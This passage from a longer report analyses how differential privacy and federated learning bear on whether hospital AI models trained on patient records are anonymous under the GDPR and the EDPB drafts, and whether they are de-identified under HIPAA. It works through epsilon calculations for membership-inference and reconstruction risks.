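The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB hadn't told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments.

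The Court held that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means of identification that it is reasonably likely to use. The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so the Court judged it from the SRB's perspective at that time, and the SRB could identify the authors.

The EDPB applies the same reasoning to a hospital that sends coded excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute can identify the patients. If the institute worked on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's perspective would apply to both. If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the patients, the data are personal for that transfer and indirectly for the recipient too.

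A model could therefore be anonymous for a software company that has no patient records, but not for an insurer that holds scans of many of the people in the training data. If the company is likely to sell the model to the insurer, it can't treat the model as anonymous just because it has no patient records itself.

### When an AI model is anonymous

In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered that it doesn't, because a model's parameters can absorb information from the training data in a form that someone may be able to recover. National authorities have to decide case by case. For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant for any person whose data went into the training:

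- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

Since the test applies to any person, a low average success rate for attacks isn't enough. A model would fail if attacks exposed 100 unusual patients, even if the other 9,900 were well protected. Differential privacy suits this requirement because its limit on privacy loss holds for every patient. The limit applies to the model's parameters and, by post-processing, to every answer the model gives.

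The EDPB names differential privacy as one of the privacy-preserving techniques authorities should look for. It adds that neither the presence nor the absence of any measure on its list is conclusive about whether a model is anonymous. Authorities should also check whether the engineers built the model as planned and how well it resists attacks such as membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered.

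The failed attack by Ziller and colleagues at an epsilon of 10⁹ therefore can't show that a model is anonymous, especially because the legal test also accounts for foreseeable advances in technology.

### The 2014 opinion and the 2026 draft

Until recently, the main European guidance on anonymisation was a 2014 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. Its test was whether anyone could still single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. The Working Party thought differential privacy might remove all three risks. But it held that the noisy results remain personal data as long as the controller keeps the original records, because the controller can then still identify people in them. Hospitals must usually keep patient records, so on that view their models could hardly ever be anonymous for the hospitals themselves.

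The EDPB takes a different position in its new draft guidelines, where it uses "anonymisation" for any process that produces anonymous data, whether or not the controller deletes the originals. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace the 2014 opinion. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the end of the public consultation. The EDPB had not finalised the guidelines by early December. The commentator digidata, in *Anonymisation After SRB*, welcomes the draft's attention to context but considers the framework too burdensome to simplify anything.

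The draft revises the three tests from 2014.

| Criterion | When data meet it | Application to a diagnostic model |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | They contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to one person | The parameters usually contain no separate patient records |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a person's record in them to data about that person elsewhere | There is nothing to match unless someone first recovers a record |
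| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from them | This is the main difficulty |

A hospital can safely treat a model as anonymous if it meets all three criteria. If the model fails one, the hospital has to examine whether that failure makes anyone identifiable.

An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests and rely on the data being tested rather than on general knowledge or facts about the population. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that learns from old loans which kinds of customers tend not to repay, then turns down a new applicant. The inference harms the applicant, but the loan dataset doesn't become personal data about them, because they were never in it. The same reasoning applies in differential privacy to the smoker with the higher insurance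 premium.

### The comparison with and without one person's record

Paragraph 71 of the draft describes three ways to find out whether an inference relies on a person's own data. A hospital can trace how someone would draw the inference, or it can compare the results with and without the person's data. If neither is possible, it can try to show that general knowledge would have led to the same conclusion.

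The comparison is very close to the definition of differential privacy. In footnote 43, the EDPB illustrates it with a man called John Smith. D is the original dataset, D′ is a copy without any data about him, and A is the anonymisation process. If an inference about him works the same way from A(D) and A(D′), it comes from the population and not from his data.

For a training run A with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.00001, let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to the right conclusion about Mr Smith. Then

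Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e² × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + 0.00001

The clearest breach described in paragraph 71 is an inference that someone can draw only when the record is included. The formula almost rules this out, because if the probability on the right is zero, the one on the left is at most 1 in 100,000. The table shows what happens when the attacker could sometimes succeed without Mr Smith's record.

| What the attacker tries to guess | Success without his record | Limit with it, from epsilon and delta | Limit with it, Gaussian noise (μ = 0.5) |
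|---|---|---|---|
| His record among a million equally likely ones | 1 in a million | 17 in a million | 11 in a million |
| His scan among 1,000 equally likely ones | 0.1% | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| His diagnosis among ten equally likely ones | 10% | 74% | 22% |
| Whether he has a condition that half of patients have | 50% | 93% | 69% |

These inferences do not work exactly the same way with and without the record. On a strict reading of the footnote, any difference would mean that the model relies on Mr Smith's data. But no useful model could meet that standard. If removing any one record never made any difference, a hospital could remove all 10,000 records one by one and still get the same model, which would have learned nothing from the patients' data.

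The draft must therefore allow some difference. The EDPB indicates how much in another footnote, where it writes that an inference should produce a "significantly different 'posterior belief' (on which an action could turn)". Epsilon limits this same change in belief, through Bayes' rule, but the EDPB gives no number for "significantly".

Differential privacy also makes the comparison practical, because one proof covers every patient. To do the same by experiment, a hospital with 10,000 patients would have to retrain the model without each of them in turn, and repeat each run many times because the noise is random.

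To match the comparison in paragraph 71, however, the proof has to establish an epsilon of 2 per patient rather than per X-ray. The EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to the same individual, which can include several images or several rows of a table. If a patient has records at several hospitals, the epsilon has to cover all of them together. Even then, a mother's file may mention her son's inherited disease, and that information stays in the dataset when the son's own file is removed.

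### Where the legal test and epsilon differ

Epsilon is the same whether an inference is harmless or very damaging. The EDPB considers the effect on the person, so a guess that a patient once had a chest X-ray and a guess that a patient has HIV can lead to different legal results at the same epsilon. In the EDPB's own, mild example of membership inference, someone works out from supposedly anonymous data that Alex belongs to a rowing club.

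The legal test also requires an attack to be accurate enough, and the attacker confident enough, for the attacker to treat someone differently because of the result. In another of the draft's examples, someone tries to infer the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation and gets one right, but can only guess which one. The EDPB concludes that this doesn't breach No Inference. Epsilon limits how much the evidence can change an attacker's confidence, but the attacker's final confidence also depends on how confident they were beforehand.

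Differential privacy is stricter than the GDPR about which attackers it considers. Its guarantee holds even against someone with unlimited computing power and every other patient's record, while the GDPR considers the means that people are realistically likely to have. A model with a much larger epsilon could therefore still be anonymous under the GDPR if nobody is likely to have the means for a successful attack. A hospital would have to defend that judgement again as the means improve. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and quicker, and recommends reassessing anonymised data from time to time.

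The GDPR is broader in other respects. The 2024 opinion covers everyone whose data went into developing the model, including during pretraining and tuning. An epsilon of 2 for the last stage of training doesn't cover the earlier stages.

### A public model

Suppose three hospitals publish a pneumonia model trained on 10,000 patients. The privacy guarantee covers all of each patient's data, with epsilon 2 and delta 0.00001, and the noise settings correspond to a μ of 0.5. All earlier stages used public images that involve no patients.

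Anyone can download the model, so the hospitals have to consider whether insurers, neighbours, journalists, criminals or foreign intelligence services could identify patients from it. The EDPB's simplified method suits this case. Hospitals using it ignore differences in what people can do and assess whether anyone could identify a patient.

The risk of extraction looks insignificant. If each patient's record is one of a million equally likely possibilities, an attacker without the model who guessed all 10,000 records would get an average of 0.01 records right. With the model, the average would be at most about 0.1. Real X-rays have far more than a million possible versions, although an attacker may be able to rule out most of them.

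Membership is harder to judge. If a person were equally likely to be in or out of the training data, an attacker's best guess would be right 60% of the time, or 88% if the hospitals could prove only epsilon and delta. But an attacker could also flag only the people for whom the evidence is strongest. Suppose the attacker has scans of a million people, including all 10,000 patients, and flags anyone whose presence the model makes more than e² times as likely. On average, the attack would flag at most about one person who was in the training data and 11 who weren't, and the attacker couldn't tell which was which.

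An attacker who starts with better information would be right more often. Suppose the attacker has narrowed the search to 20,000 people, half of whom were in the training data. The same rule would still flag about one patient from the training data on average, but only about 0.1 people who weren't in it, so 89% of flags would be correct. The EDPB states that a technique can be successful even if it works against only one individual in a large dataset.

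The hospitals could reply that the calculation assumes an attacker who knows the records of all the other patients, which no outsider is reasonably likely to have. They could also argue that each patient's risk of such a strong signal was insignificant before training, at about 1 in 11,000. An authority might answer that it has to judge the published model, in which the noise may already have left one patient exposed. Neither EDPB document settles whether the probability before or after training counts. The hospitals could attack their own model first and publish it only if the attack fails, but that decision would depend on patient records and so would use part of the privacy budget.

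There is a good case that this model is anonymous. Correctly identifying someone as part of the training data reveals only that they had a chest X-ray at one of three hospitals. An attacker who could narrow the search to 20,000 people probably knew nearly as much already.

The case for anonymity is much weaker for a public model trained only on patients with HIV. Suppose an insurer believes an applicant has a 1% chance of being in the training data, and that treatment would cost €20,000 a year. The expected cost is €200 a year. If the model raised the probability to 6.9%, the worst case for an epsilon of 2, the expected cost would be €1,380. With Gaussian noise, the probability would stay at or below 2.5% in 19 of 20 releases, but even 2.5% would raise the expected cost to about €500. The insurer still wouldn't know whether the applicant has HIV, but the increase could change how it treats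 the application.

Hospitals could reduce this danger without changing epsilon by training on people with and without HIV, so that membership no longer reveals the diagnosis. An attacker could still try to infer a particular patient's HIV status from the model, and the limits on guessing a diagnosis would apply.

Later models trained on the same patients' data also add to the privacy risk. The EDPB notes that attacks often combine several sets of results from the same original data. If the hospitals publish a new model every year, an authority should look at the total epsilon for all of them.

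### A model inside one hospital

If the hospitals don't publish the pneumonia model, and only the hospital that supplied 6,000 of the 10,000 patients uses it, fewer people can attack it. The EDPB accepts that an internal model may need different levels of testing from a public one. A hospital can use the draft's contextual approach in this case, which examines what each person with likely access could do in practice.

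The hospital's own staff are unusually capable attackers, because they may have access to all its patients' records and a list of those in the training set. But they would learn little from attacking the model that they couldn't look up directly. It is less clear whether the model counts as personal data for the hospital. The 2014 opinion implies that it does while the hospital keeps the records. Under the draft, the comparison with and without a patient's record gives the same result for the hospital as for anyone else, because the limit doesn't depend on what an attacker already knows. That supports treating the model as anonymous for the hospital too.

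Whether the model is anonymous has limited practical effect, because the hospital must protect the underlying records either way. It could matter if a patient asked the hospital to erase their data. If the model is anonymous, the hospital could delete the record and keep the model.

The other 4,000 patients went to the partner hospitals, so an employee could learn something new about them. A nurse with access to a neighbour's old scan might try to find out whether the neighbour was treated elsewhere. This would rarely matter for a pneumonia model, but with an HIV model it could reveal a secret to someone who knows the patient, so limiting access to staff doesn't make that model safe.

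People outside the hospital matter to the assessment only if they are likely to get the model. The EDPB treats good security as a reason to leave unauthorised users out of the assessment, but does not consider security alone enough to make data anonymous. In one example, a research institute with strong security still considers accidental disclosure, hacking and requests from public authorities. It then asks who would know that a particular patient was in the dataset. Relatives and friends might know, but the institute concludes that they are extremely unlikely to receive the data after a leak.

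Differential privacy is especially valuable if security fails. A model trained without noise may be anonymous to outsiders only while they can't access it, and if it were stolen, the hospital would have to reassess it and perhaps report a data breach. A patient-level epsilon of 2 would limit what a thief could infer about any patient just as much as if the model were public. An internal pneumonia model with both this guarantee and access controls therefore has a stronger claim to anonymity than it would with either alone.

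### Proposed changes to the definition

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the current definition still applies. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would have added a rule to Article 4(1) that information isn't necessarily personal data for one organisation merely because another can identify the person.

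The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the addition in a joint opinion in February 2026. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the addition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). That month, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed it from its draft, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026).

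To clarify the law, the Council of the EU proposed in one draft a new Article 29a, which would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation. Its June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added a paragraph on passing coded data to a third party who could identify people. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the Council kept the focus on each organisation's actual capabilities only in a non-binding recital.

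The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position keeps the present definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once it has agreed on its own position.

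Even the Commission's version would make little difference to a public model, which anyone could download, including insurers and criminals. It would matter more for a model that a hospital gives to a single company, but *EDPS v SRB* already allows that company to argue that the data are anonymous from its perspective. A required EDPB opinion could affect hospitals more if it included numerical criteria, but the Council's draft doesn't require the opinion to specify an epsilon.

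## What does the GDPR require of hospitals during training?

The GDPR applies from the start of training, even if the finished model is anonymous, because training on patient records involves processing health data. It still applies when the records stay inside each hospital, as the data protection authorities for Spain and for the EU institutions point out in a joint report on federated learning (AEPD and EDPS, 2025).

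Anonymising personal data is also processing. In DP-SGD, the hospital adds noise at every training step, so training and anonymisation are a single calculation. The EDPB presumes in its anonymisation draft that anonymisation has the same legal basis as the processing before it if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purpose. Hospitals therefore shouldn't need a separate legal basis for adding the noise.

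According to the EDPB, if a hospital trains a model unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, though authorities can still act against the hospital for the training. If the model contains personal data, any other organisation that deploys it should first check that it was trained lawfully.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) are the most detailed guidance on research with patient records. They are a draft, open for comment until 25 June 2026, according to *Guidelines on data processing for scientific research* (2026) on the Icelandic public-services site Island.is.

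### A legal basis and an exception for health data

Each hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6. It also needs an exception under Article 9(2), because Article 9 otherwise prohibits processing health data.

Hospitals usually collect X-rays to treat patients, not to train models. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, but only if the research is genuine. The EDPB looks for a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of benefiting society, and the potential to add to knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways. Three hospitals with a research protocol, ethical approval and a plan to publish would probably meet all six criteria. A company that tunes its product on patient records and publishes nothing might not, although a commercial motive alone doesn't disqualify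 a project.

Under Article 6, a public hospital can often rely on a task in the public interest, which must have a basis in EU or national law. A private hospital may be able to rely on its legitimate interests, which public authorities can't do when carrying out their tasks. Either can ask for consent, but it can't make treatment conditional on consent to unrelated research. Hospitals in the same federation may use different legal bases. Horst, Loustalot and colleagues (2025) stress in *Federated learning* that each participant must establish its own.

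To satisfy Article 9(2), hospitals can rely mainly on explicit consent or a law that permits the research. The EDPB gives examples of such laws from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden. Member states can add their own conditions for health and genetic data, so a federation across five countries may have to follow five sets of rules.

Consent can be broad if the hospitals don't yet know which studies they will run. In one of the EDPB's examples, university hospitals ask patients to agree to research in a range of medical disciplines through a federated database. The consent covers data from five years of treatment, after which the hospitals ask again. An ethics committee must also approve each project.

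Neither federated learning nor differential privacy provides a legal basis or an exception. They are most useful to a hospital that relies on legitimate interests, because it must show that there is no less intrusive way to reach its goal. If federated learning would work as well as pooling the records, pooling becomes hard to justify. The hospital must then weigh its interests against those of patients, and the noise added by differential privacy reduces the risk to patients. But the EDPB doesn't count a measure as extra mitigation if the GDPR already requires it, so a hospital that needs the noise to meet its security duties can't also count it when weighing those interests.

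### Hospitals as joint controllers

Organisations that decide together why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. An organisation can be a controller without seeing the data.

One example in the EDPB's research draft resembles a federation of hospitals. A drug company, several university hospitals and a research institute write a joint protocol for a study of lymphoma treatment. The records stay in separate databases, which the partners search through a shared interface, and a committee whose members have equal votes runs the system. The EDPB considers all the partners joint controllers for the study and the federated database. Each hospital remains the sole controller for treating its own patients. If the drug company later uses the data for its own project, it is the sole controller for that project.

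Three hospitals that jointly choose a model, the patients to include and the training method would probably be joint controllers, even though none of them sees the others' X-rays. A hospital that only follows a protocol written by others may be a processor. Providing money or advice alone doesn't make an organisation a controller.

Joint controllers must set out their responsibilities in an agreement and make it available to patients. Patients can exercise their rights against any joint controller and claim compensation from any of them, so every hospital has a reason to care how the others add noise. If one hospital sets its noise multiplier to zero by mistake, its patients lose their differential privacy guarantee and could bring a claim against a hospital that did everything correctly. Neither federated learning nor differential privacy removes this shared responsibility.

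### The aggregation server and the status of updates

The AEPD and the EDPS warn against assuming that model updates are anonymous. They accept that reconstructing training data from updates is difficult and works for only some of the data. When designing the system, the controller must decide case by case whether anyone could extract information about a patient from what the sites exchange.

The GDPR's requirements depend partly on whether the server's operator acts for the hospitals. Under paragraph 15 of the anonymisation draft, if the operator processes updates on the hospitals' behalf, the hospitals' perspective determines whether the updates are personal data. If the operator decides why and how to use the updates, its own means of identifying patients count.

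| What the server receives | Server acts for the hospitals | Server acts independently |
|---|---|---|
| Exact updates | Probably personal data | Personal data if the server has or can get the means to identify patients |
| Updates that already contain enough noise to protect each patient | Strong case for anonymity | Strong case for anonymity |
| Masked updates that each contain a share of the noise | Probably personal data in encrypted form | Good case for anonymity if collusion is unlikely |

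A server operator that only averages updates according to the hospitals' protocol acts on their behalf. Each hospital could use its own X-rays to test whether a particular image contributed to an exact update, so it would struggle to argue that the update is anonymous. The operator is then a processor, even if its staff could never identify anyone. It must have a contract with the hospitals, keep the updates secure and report data breaches to the hospitals. If it goes beyond its instructions, for example by keeping the updates to build its own product, it breaks the GDPR and becomes a controller for that use.

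If a hospital adds noise to its updates before sending them, they may be anonymous even for the hospital, in which case the server isn't a processor for them. Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows, so the argument for anonymity is almost as strong from the hospital's perspective as from the server's. For the argument to hold, the guarantee must cover each patient rather than each image, and the epsilon must account for every update the server receives during the run. An authority might disagree, so hospitals would be wise to sign a processor contract anyway.

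When the server adds the noise, it first receives the exact updates. The noise may help make the finished model anonymous, but it is added too late to affect whether the updates are personal data.

Secure aggregation is harder to classify. Each hospital knows its own mask and could remove it, so to that hospital the masked message is like encrypted patient data. The unmasked message contains only that hospital's share of the noise, which is too little for an epsilon of 2. A server that acts for the hospitals is therefore likely to be a processor. An independent server can read only the sum, which has the full amount of noise. There is a good case that the data it receives are anonymous, unless it is likely to get help from enough hospitals to undo the protection. A contract forbidding such help is useful, but the EDPB accepts contracts only as a complement to technical measures.

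The operator of an independent server that receives exact updates has a weaker case than the research institute in the EDPB's example. That institute never returns the data to the hospital, but an aggregation server sends a new model to the hospitals in every round. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own contribution from the average and recover the other's exact update. Each hospital may also have treated some of the other's patients. The operator therefore has to consider the hospitals' abilities as well as its own.

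If the updates are personal data, hospitals that send them to a server outside the European Economic Area must also comply with the GDPR's rules on international transfers.

### Information for patients and their rights

A hospital that wants to use existing records for research must tell patients before it starts, early enough for them to consider the effects and use their rights. If it no longer has contact details and can't get them without disproportionate effort, the EDPB suggests reaching patients through websites, notices in clinics, advertisements and patient organisations. Joint controllers that never see the records must also inform patients, though one hospital can do this for the others.

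If updates are personal data for a hospital, the hospital must tell patients who receives them. Under *EDPS v SRB*, this applies even if the recipient can't identify anyone. The AEPD and the EDPS also want people to know about the risk that someone could reconstruct their data from updates or models. Hospitals must not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if patients are still identifiable.

Differential privacy lets a hospital describe the remaining risk more precisely, but the hospital has the same duty to inform patients. Patients may need new information if that risk changes. The EDPB cites untested technology and unexpected new partners, especially outside the European Economic Area, as examples. Raising epsilon from 2 to 8 halfway through a project could reasonably count as such a change.

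Patients who withdraw their consent can ask the hospital to erase their data, unless it has another legal basis for keeping the data. Research has an exception, but only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB thinks this is less likely when a study has many participants. Differential privacy makes the exception even harder to use, because a hospital that has proved that one patient's record has little effect on its model can hardly argue that the research depends on that record. The hospital could remove the record from later training batches, while the noise limits what earlier steps reveal about the patient. If the model isn't anonymous, the erasure request may also apply to the model.

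When the legal basis is public interest or legitimate interests, patients can also object for reasons related to their own situation. For example, a patient may have a rare disease that could make them identifiable even without a name. The hospital can refuse if it needs the data for a task in the public interest, but it must still consider the patient's circumstances.

### Data minimisation

Hospitals may use only the personal data they need. Federated learning helps because other organisations receive model parameters instead of records. But it doesn't change how much data each hospital uses for its own training, as the AEPD and the EDPS note. If a pneumonia model needs only the X-ray and the diagnosis, the hospital shouldn't load the rest of the patient's file.

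Differential privacy limits what the model reveals about each patient, but it can increase the amount of data hospitals need. A larger cohort makes a noisy model more accurate at the same epsilon. The GDPR's data minimisation principle allows a large cohort, but the hospital has to show why the research needs one.

Protecting whole patients rather than single images also requires a code that links all of a patient's images, so the hospital can't remove every identifier before training. It can use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and the key is stored separately. If the guarantee covers patients who visit several hospitals, the hospitals may have to match patients' identities, which is further processing of personal data.

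Checking data quality creates a similar conflict. The central server can't inspect the records, so the AEPD and EDPS describe methods in which it collects statistics about each site's data or finds the entries that two sites have in common. These exchanges also reveal information, and the epsilon for training doesn't cover them unless the hospitals add noise to them and include them in the privacy budget.

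### Protection by design and security

Article 25 requires hospitals to build data protection into a system from the start and to limit processing by default. Federated learning and differential privacy suit this duty well because hospitals have to decide before training begins where the data stay and who adds the noise. Article 25 doesn't name either technique or set an epsilon. It allows hospitals to consider the state of the art, the cost and the risk, so a consortium could decide against noise if it had good reasons and effective alternatives.

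Article 32 requires security that matches the risk. Without a central store of records, a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. But a federation has more computers and connections to defend, and attackers can choose the weakest. Horst and colleagues recommend encrypting the communication channels, including those that carry model parameters.

Noise limits what someone can learn from a stolen model or update, but it doesn't protect the original records, which still need access controls and encryption.

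Security also includes protection against tampering. A compromised hospital could train on false data or send a harmful update. AEPD and EDPS describe defences that look for unusual updates, but secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Consortia may therefore have to accept weaker protection against tampering to keep updates confidential, or use a method that checks updates without revealing them. The server or a secure protocol can limit how far one hospital moves the model in a round by clipping each hospital's update. Having each hospital clip its own patients' gradients does not give the same protection, because a dishonest hospital can skip that step.

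### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment for large-scale processing of health data, so most hospital federations will need one. The hospitals must describe the risks to patients and decide how to reduce them. The EDPB tells researchers to consider the amount and type of data, links with other datasets, possible re-identification and the risks of publishing the results.

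The AEPD and EDPS expect federated learning to help show that the processing is proportionate. Differential privacy adds a calculated limit on several privacy risks, if the hospitals state what the epsilon covers.

The assessment must also cover risks other than privacy. The EDPB asks researchers to consider discrimination, stigma, and effects on relatives and vulnerable groups. Noise can increase some of these risks. At an epsilon of 2, it made the HIV model for 13 cities barely better than guessing. It can also hide the few cases from which a model might learn to recognise a rare disease. If doctors will use the model, an assessment that lists noise as a safeguard should also list missed diagnoses and unequal accuracy as risks.

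### Research safeguards under Article 89

Under Article 89, researchers must use anonymous data if they can achieve their purpose that way. Otherwise, they should use pseudonymised data where possible. Training usually needs individual records, but the organisations that receive the model updates may not need them.

The EDPB applies this rule to sharing. If a recipient's research doesn't require data that could identify anyone, the sender must anonymise the data first. This gives hospitals a strong legal reason to add noise before they send updates to an independent organisation, as long as the noisy updates still produce a useful pneumonia model. If noise at an epsilon of 2 ruins the model, anonymous updates can't achieve the purpose, and the hospitals will need other safeguards.

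The draft's examples of safeguards include federated databases, ethical review, secure computing environments and penalties for attempts to re-identify people. Its examples of privacy-enhancing technologies are synthetic data and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. It doesn't mention differential privacy, but the list is only illustrative. Hospitals that use noise to anonymise data must follow the state of the art and, for as long as they keep the data, regularly check that the protection still works.

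### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is an EU regulation on access to health data, published on 5 March 2025. It will give researchers a common procedure for reusing records that hospitals collected for treatment, which the regulation calls secondary use. National health data access bodies will decide on applications and issue permits. The permitted purposes include scientific research, which covers training and testing algorithms.

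As adopted, the EHDS rules on secondary use apply to most types of data from 26 March 2029, and to some others, including genetic data, from 26 March 2031. According to the EDPB, once the rules apply, a private organisation that relies on legitimate interests will be able to use Article 53 of the EHDS as its exception under Article 9(2) of the GDPR. Until then, it must rely on consent or another law for that exception. Patients will have the right to opt out of secondary use without giving a reason.

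Researchers with a permit will work in a secure processing environment and may download only non-personal data. In federated training across several countries, an update would have to leave each environment in every round, so the researchers would need to show that the updates contain no personal data. They would have a much stronger case if they added enough noise inside the environment to protect each patient over the whole run than if they sent exact updates.

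## Can epsilon 2 meet HIPAA's de-identification standard?

A patient-level epsilon of 2 can help a US hospital show that a model meets HIPAA's de-identification standard, but no value of epsilon is enough by itself. In practice, a qualified expert has to conclude that the people who will receive the model are very unlikely to identify a patient with it. If the model meets the standard, HIPAA's Privacy Rule doesn't restrict how the hospital uses or shares it.

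The main official explanation of the standard is the 2012 *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but it shows what HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces HIPAA, would look for in an investigation.

### Protected health information

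HIPAA applies to covered entities, which are health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and health care providers that electronically conduct certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. It also applies to their business associates, outside organisations that handle patient data for them. Nearly all US hospitals are covered entities.

Protected health information (PHI) relates to a person's health, health care or payment for that care, and either identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify them. HHS explains that a name in a phone book isn't PHI, but a name listed with the fact that a certain clinic treated the person is. Membership inference can reveal the same kind of fact. Someone who infers that Mr X was in a pneumonia model's training data learns that one of the hospitals treated him, even if they learn nothing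 about the condition of his lungs.

HHS also gives the example of a health plan report that states only that the average age of its members is 45. The report isn't PHI because, although the plan calculated the average from individual records, nobody could reasonably expect to identify a member from it. Updates and model weights (the parameters of a trained model) also combine many records, so a hospital might hope that the same reasoning applies to them.

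It applies less well when the figures are precise and numerous. Suppose a plan has 1,000 members with an average age of exactly 45. One member leaves, and the plan publishes an average of 44.955 for the remaining 999. The ages totaled 45,000 before and about 44,910 after, so the member who left was 90. If the plan had rounded both averages to 45, nobody could have worked this out.

An exact update often contains millions of precise values, and the server receives a new update in every round. In experiments by Ziller and colleagues, a dishonest server recovered nearly every image from updates without noise. Hospitals should therefore treat exact updates as PHI. The final weights of a logistic regression with twelve inputs, trained on 10,000 patients, are much closer to an aggregate statistic such as the patients' average age.

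Even for such a small model, a hospital shouldn't rely on the comparison alone. Under HIPAA, a covered entity may determine that health information isn't identifiable only by using one of the two methods in 45 CFR 164.514, Safe Harbor or expert determination.

### Safe Harbor

Under Safe Harbor, a hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifiers for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, device serial numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. Dates can show only the year, and ages over 89 go into a single category of 90 or older. The hospital can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last item on the list is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

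The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining information. HHS interprets "actual knowledge" as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital has such knowledge if someone tells it that the recipient has an algorithm that can identify the patients, but not merely because it knows of studies about such algorithms.

These rules suit tables and documents, where an employee can find a date and delete it. A neural network's weights have no such fields, so a hospital could point out that none of the listed identifiers appears in them, even though an attacker might be able to extract a training image. The actual-knowledge condition adds little protection, because a hospital that never tested its model would meet it more easily than one that ran a test and found a successful attack. Passing Safe Harbor this way would show almost nothing about the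 risk to patients.

Safe Harbor is more useful before training. If a hospital removes the identifiers from its records and meets the knowledge condition, the records are no longer PHI, and HIPAA doesn't restrict training on them or sharing the resulting model. This could work for a pneumonia model that needs only the X-ray and the diagnosis, though the hospital would have to delete any names or dates printed on the images. It wouldn't work for a model that needs exact admission dates.

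Safe Harbor also causes problems for patients who visit several hospitals. To give such a patient a single privacy guarantee, the hospitals need a shared code for matching records. Safe Harbor doesn't allow the code to be derived from information about the patient, such as a name or Social Security number, yet hospitals that don't exchange names have little else to calculate the same code from. Expert determination is more flexible. Under it, HHS allows codes derived from PHI with a cryptographic hash function if an expert finds that the data meet the standard and the keys aren't disclosed to the recipients.

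Differential privacy limits the risk that someone can learn about a patient from the result, and that limit is the kind of evidence an expert needs under HIPAA's Expert Determination method. Differential privacy doesn't remove any of the identifiers on the Safe Harbor list.

### Expert determination

For expert determination, a person with suitable knowledge and experience applies generally accepted statistical and scientific methods to the information. The expert must find a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could use it, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify a patient. The expert must also document the methods and results, which OCR can ask to see. The expert needs no particular degree or certificate, but OCR would examine their training and practical experience with de-identification.

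HHS sets no numerical level of risk that always counts as very small, because the risk from the same data depends on who receives it. HHS also states that there is no universal value of k for k-anonymity, an older method in which every released record must match at least k people. Its example uses a k of 2. So neither an expert justifying an epsilon of 2 nor OCR rejecting an epsilon of 3 could rely on a numerical rule alone.

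The regulation doesn't require any particular method either. HHS describes deleting values, making them less specific, and perturbation, which replaces values with slightly different ones. In its example of perturbation, a patient's reported age is a random value within two years of the true one. DP-SGD adds noise to gradients instead of patient records, but an expert may still use it. An expert could also approve a model trained without noise, given other good evidence that the recipient couldn't identify anyone.

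The usefulness of the data doesn't determine whether it meets the standard. At an epsilon of 2, the HIV model for 13 European cities was barely better than guessing. A US hospital with the same result couldn't justify the risk at an epsilon of 90 by arguing that the model needed an epsilon that high, but it could look for another method that kept the risk very small.

HHS expects the expert to look for the record that is most vulnerable to identification. That record is difficult to find when the data has been used to train a neural network, since nobody can tell from the weights which patient they reveal most about. A patient-level privacy guarantee makes this search unnecessary because it covers every patient.

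### An example with a software company

Suppose three US hospitals train a pneumonia model on 10,000 patients with a patient-level epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.00001. They want to give the weights to an X-ray software company, and they hire an expert.

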